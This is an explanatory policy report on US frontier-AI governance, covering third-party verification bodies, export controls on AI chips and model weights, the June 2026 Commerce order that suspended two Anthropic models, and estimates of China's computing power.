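Nguyen and colleagues consider credit rating the closest analogy. Banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

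Mistakes by an independent verification organization (IVO) could take longer to show than a credit rating agency's. Bonds default often enough to expose a bad rating agency eventually, but AI catastrophes should be rare, so a careless IVO might go unnoticed for years. To catch it sooner, the government would need to repeat some assessments itself, which the FRONTIER Act allows but does not require.

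### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also sketches four ways to make AI developers protect their systems from theft, misuse and tampering. The ratings below are the researchers' judgments.

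| Model | Who runs it | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Auditors and inspectors, plus government experts who try to break in | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing | Third-party assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
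| Industry-led certification | An industry consortium | Third-party assessors | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No formal checks | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues think government-led regimes with strict standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but that the voluntary models might be preferable if the risk is less severe.

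The table does not settle the argument about IVOs, because the models with third-party assessors are also the voluntary ones. The FRONTIER Act would legally require companies to use private assessors. RAND's ratings suggest that compulsion matters a great deal, but they can't show how much a private assessor would weaken it.

### A government backstop, and its price

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to do the testing at first, because no private market for it exists yet. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that officials could gradually hand testing over to approved private bodies once a market develops, but that the government must always keep the power to act if those bodies fail. ARI also opposes a bargain like Ball's, because it does not want compliance with federal rules to protect developers from lawsuits.

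If a public agency did the testing first, its officials would learn what a good assessment looks like by doing some themselves before they had to license private testers. However, the agency would still be exposed to pressure from the White House, and Congress would have to fund a much larger agency.

Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, whether the agency tests models itself or private bodies do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has called for the same minimum, nearly seven times CAISI's recent budget of $15 million. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $100 million would pay for about 285 people, or far fewer once CAISI had bought the computing power it needed. To reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a developer would have to spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, and $100 million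 is about 3 per cent of that.

IVOs would move most of the cost of testing to developers. The government would still need people who could spot a bad assessment, and the FRONTIER Act does not authorise extra money for CAISI. Without that money, officials could license testers whose work they are not equipped to check.

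## How do export controls reach chips and AI models?

American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require companies to get permission before exporting. Since October 2022, BIS has used this power mainly on the chips that train and run AI models. It has had less success controlling the models themselves. Its one general rule on model weights never took effect, and lawyers still disagree about whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American server counts as an export.

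### From the statute to a licence

The Act covers exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. These include the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a code. Nvidia's best AI chips come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its code, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and rarely need a licence.

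BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments about applications, and applicants can learn roughly what to expect from the regulations. Under a "presumption of denial", officials will refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items.

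The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence for items other buyers could get without one. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has been on it since 2019. A listed company could get round this by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the new rule as part of a trade truce with China. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, though BIS could renew it.

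Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and they can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign-made items if they were made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from that technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American design software or machines, so the rule can also cover chips designed by non-American companies.

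Under the deemed-export rule, a company can be treated as exporting technology even if the technology stays in the country. The rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form in which software runs. Letting a foreign colleague use a program is therefore not normally a deemed export, but showing that colleague how it works may be.

Nvidia received single-company letters from BIS, which lawyers call "is-informed" letters, well before Anthropic did. In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia one about its A100 and H100 chips, six weeks before publishing a general rule. In April 2025, BIS sent another about the H20, a chip Nvidia had built to stay within the published limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

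### Few outside checks

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version, and people harmed by the rule can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of this, including the provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The main exception is that BIS must offer a company a hearing before it imposes a civil fine.

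The president must also notify a House and a Senate committee before amending the regulations, and explain why, but the committees can't veto the change. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so it probably doesn't require notice.

BIS uses the exemption routinely. It cited section 4821 when it changed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026 without a comment period. Its November 2026 rule on remote computing took effect the day it was published, and the public then had 60 days to comment. Moving this fast is defensible, because a company with six months' notice of a chip ban would use the time to stockpile chips.

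The exemption long predates export controls on AI. The 1979 export statute had almost the same wording, and according to a paper published by the National Academies, no other major export-control statute shielded officials from judicial review in this way. By 1991 the procedure was contentious enough that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, issued a formal recommendation, *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. Congress kept the exemption anyway when it rewrote the law in 2018.

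A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the Act. But it can't easily bring the ordinary complaint that an agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons, which is probably the complaint a developer would most want to bring if officials had misjudged its model.

### Measuring a chip

BIS needed a definition that would cover data-centre processors but not games consoles. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold Chinese customers an otherwise similar chip under the name A800.

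A year later BIS dropped the data-rate test, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length makes the results comparable. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 990 × 16 = 15,840. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

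BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining more small, efficient chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits too. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below one of the thresholds at 2,400, but it has fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model answers questions. BIS eventually stopped H20 sales to China by letter. The administration reversed that decision in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

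Other rules dealt with the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued in December, added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and new rules on foreign-made products. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the following month, required chip factories and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips were for AI data centres unless they had grounds to think otherwise. This made it harder for a Chinese designer to order restricted chips through a front company.

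### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved export license applications for some powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The performance figures here are rounded from the manufacturers' specifications.

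| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence policy for exports to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The ceiling sits just above the MI325X, so officials seem to have chosen the chips first and the numbers second. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must meet several conditions:

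- American customers must not have to wait longer for their orders, and production for China must not take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. If it has sold 600,000 there, it can send up to 300,000 to China.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
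- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to come to America for testing before they go to China. This detour also helps the government collect money. President Trump had said it would take 25 per cent of the sales, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips entering the country.

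The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get a more favourable review for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. The licence requirement in Kuala Lumpur dated from November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

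### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. For years American law allowed this. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

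The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send or transfer chips when the sender knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. BIS did not declare cloud computing itself an export.

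"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, in one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide to the rule. At 15,840 TPP each, that is about 758 H200s. A Malaysian operator could therefore rent 700 H200s to a Chinese developer without triggering this requirement, but not 800. A cluster of 758 is small by frontier standards. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. But the rule is also meant to restrict running advanced models, which takes much less computation than training them.

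Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter files reports.

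The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule itself, which is unusual. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge.

### Bills in Congress

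BIS can loosen chip rules as quickly as it tightens them, and some members of Congress want to limit that freedom. In early December 2026 three bills were on their way into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Those chips already face a presumption of denial, so the bill would mainly prevent the administration from relaxing that policy. Senator Jim Banks got the bill into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

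The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, so that officials could spot smuggling. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines and aims to align allied countries' controls with American ones. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House text included both bills and the AI Overwatch Act, and that Congress was on track to pass all three within days.

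The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items directly. The bill would still matter after the November rule, because that rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a chip that stays in a Virginia data centre.

### The attempt to control model weights

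In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control the models themselves. It did so in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion rule, which was mostly about chips. The rule divided the world into 18 close allies, which could buy freely, a large middle group, which faced limits, and the countries under an arms embargo. Most countries in the middle group could each import a total of 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, with extra allowances for approved companies.

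The rule also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since an adversary could download the better one. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have narrowed the control, and a Chinese company could have freed some American weights from it by publishing its own.

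Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, when it also removed 4E091. The control list now has no entry specifically for model weights, although BIS can still send a developer a letter.

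BIS's regulations generally do not apply to published technology and software. Even if they did, published weights would be difficult to control because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download on a fast home connection.

### Is using a model an export?

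Foreigners normally use closed models without receiving the weights, and BIS's older opinions suggest that this is not an export. According to the Wiley alert, BIS held that a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act also seem to assume that current law doesn't fully cover remote access, since otherwise they would have less need for the bill.

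Export controls may still reach some uses of a model. An answer could contain controlled technology, such as detailed help with designing an advanced chip, and sending it to a user in China might well be an export. That would justify controlling some answers, though hardly every use of the model. BIS can also restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence work, whether or not anything crosses a border, but that power doesn't cover ordinary uses such as helping a student in Toronto with an essay.

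Companies may have to act before the law is settled. In June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that controls on a model could extend to automated requests from a company's internal tools, and that foreign employees' use of those tools could count as a deemed export. A cautious company would therefore need to know the nationality of everyone whose work might reach the model, including people who never chose to use it.

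### What happened with encryption

In the 1990s the US government tried to control the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. Companies could export mass-market products fairly easily only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one from Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

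The export rule weakened the encryption that many Americans used, even though it did not restrict domestic use. Netscape made a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else. Americans who wanted the strong version had to show they were entitled to it, so many settled for the weak one. Other companies found it easier to sell one weak product everywhere. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had reduced the availability of strong encryption inside the United States. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which software makers had never removed.

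Opponents of the controls exploited the odd fact that officials did not restrict printed books. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet in 1991, and he spent three years under criminal investigation before prosecutors dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people overseas could scan back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him, two to one. It held that encryption source code was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a court to review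 a final refusal. The full appeals court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security could still justify restrictions.

These cases leave the status of model weights open. People write source code and others learn from reading it, but a model can have a trillion weights, which nobody reads. A court could reasonably decide that weights are more like a machine part than an essay. If it decided that publishing them was speech, the objections in *Bernstein* would pose a problem for BIS, because the 2018 Act also exempts most of the agency's decisions from judicial review.

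The government loosened its controls on encryption exports partly because of the courts, but also because of commercial and political pressure. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones that could supply it. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. A majority of House members had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

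The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can limit foreign AI development by controlling advanced chips, because developers still need thousands of them to train a frontier model and can't copy them over the internet. Earlier regulators had no similar way to control encryption, which foreign programmers could match with a textbook and an ordinary computer. Chip controls lose most of this advantage once a developer publishes a model's weights.

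## What happened when an export order took two frontier models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lawyers had not settled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, but Commerce acted as though it does. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

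### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are one model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, in a report carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Any such approval had no legal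 force, because the testing scheme of 2 June was voluntary.

Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein relays the government's version of what followed, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

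Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It shut both models down that evening but kept its older models available.

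Users in the United States and allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they went offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada.

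### Recklessness or overreaction?

The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

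Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found them. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

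These accounts are partly compatible, since the finding may have been minor and Anthropic may still have turned down officials who thought it was serious. The comparison with other models is the company's best evidence because outsiders could repeat it, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But officials may reasonably have taken one bypass as a sign that worse ones existed. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

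The government's case is harder to judge because it has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

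Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the shutdown. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

### How the models came back

Commerce restored access in two steps, after daily talks with the company.

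| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce allows selected American organisations to use it |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to selected American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

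Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it, because they could approve a short list of Mythos customers but not the whole public. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also exempted foreign staff at Anthropic and the partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order had excluded Anthropic's foreign researchers for two weeks, and Rozenshtein had warned that this might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

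To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick's letter of 30 June records the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued work it was already doing.

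Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition could cover almost anything. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about specific measures in June, though Commerce would have no duty to follow it.

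### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI launched a preview for about 20 organisations and said it planned a general release in the coming weeks.

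People involved described the arrangement differently. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). When the restrictions ended in early July, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

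The official was right about the law, since nobody had sent OpenAI an order. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer doubts that review is truly voluntary when the government can threaten export controls. Kessler came close to confirming this in July. A congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skipped the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew this.

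### Was the order legal?

Commerce cited two sources of authority in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

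Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that Commerce often sends companies such letters, but that the breadth of this one is unprecedented. The lawyers who have examined the letter raise four main problems.

The order raises the question of whether a model is "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick did not identify any such item. The Biden administration's abandoned rule had covered model weights, which fit the definition more easily because someone who obtains them can run the model.

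*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that access to the model probably isn't an export. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code.

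Commerce could reply that a rival can learn a lot from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. That is a good answer on the text of the rules, but it may be less convincing to a judge who thinks distillation has become easy.

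The military-intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give officials some factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before officials treat something as an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that letters imposing such export orders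 don't need one. His answer fits the military-intelligence rule better than the emerging-technology provision the members had asked about.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority "facially plausible". He suggested that some individual answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology even if access to the model does not. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricts the models themselves, not particular answers. Commerce would also have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

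The president's emergency economic powers are an uncertain alternative. Treasury sanctions on Russia already use them to cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

### Why the courts did not settle it

Because export controls are exempt from most judicial review, Commerce owed Anthropic little explanation. The company could still have challenged Commerce's legal authority, but it negotiated instead. HSF Kramer advises other companies that negotiating may be quicker than suing.

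Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the export statute and the emergency-powers law, and that Legion could never regain the competitive ground it was losing. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which ended the urgency and probably removed much of the reason for a judge to intervene.

A challenge might have failed anyway. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. It cites Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some lawyers had expected the label to be thrown out as soon as it reached a court, but the dispute was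 still going on in June.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge decided much of the Pentagon case in Anthropic's favour in August, though a narrower case was still pending. The judge had already blocked the Pentagon's measures temporarily, so a court can act before its final ruling. Even so, the August decision took about six months to reach, while the whole export dispute was over in less than three weeks.

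### The case for acting first

Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the best defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to cut off access first and argue about the technical details later. Commerce cut off access within hours. It also had no obvious alternative, because no federal law let an agency stop the release of a dangerous model. Egan similarly argues that unless the government adopts broader safety rules, Commerce may have nothing to use except private orders to single companies.

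The defence is convincing for the first few days but less so for the rest of June, when Commerce had time to publish its reasons or hear Anthropic's evidence in a formal proceeding. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes an emergency power under which the order would have lapsed after 72 hours unless officials had gone to a judge.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If people could misuse Fable 5 for hacking, American criminals could do so as easily as foreign ones, but the order did not restrict Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A similar order might therefore let American customers, including criminals, keep their access next time.

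Some critics suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. Dean Ball, who worked for the Trump administration on AI policy, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The limits on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against the punishment theory, since OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch.

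Foreign governments had reason to worry whatever Washington's motive. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order cut off allied cyber defenders, and that the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks officials may have had a legitimate security concern or overreacted to one. In either case, a European hospital or bank that depended on the model would have lost it.

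### Since June

The government has not turned the June order into a general rule. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". BIS's November rule on remote access covers chips in data centres but not access to models.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could put models above a stated technical threshold into a temporary category on its control list. Every developer would then at least know what worries the government. Commerce would still have to show that using a model is an export.

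Lutnick has since reconciled with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Commerce does not appear to have issued another order against a model since June, but it sends these orders as private letters. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it.

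## Have chip export controls slowed rivals, and at what cost?

The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but chip controls have been in force since October 2022, which is long enough to look for results. Supporters claim that the controls have reduced China's computing power, that this has slowed Chinese AI development, and that AI is safer as a result. There is good evidence that China has fewer advanced chips than it would have without the controls. The shortage has probably slowed its AI development too, though nobody can say by how many months. Evidence that AI is safer as a result is much harder to find.

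### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the fullest public tally of the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made domestically or used over the internet.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
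|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Used remotely, in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and reached almost the same figure. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it may be partly luck.

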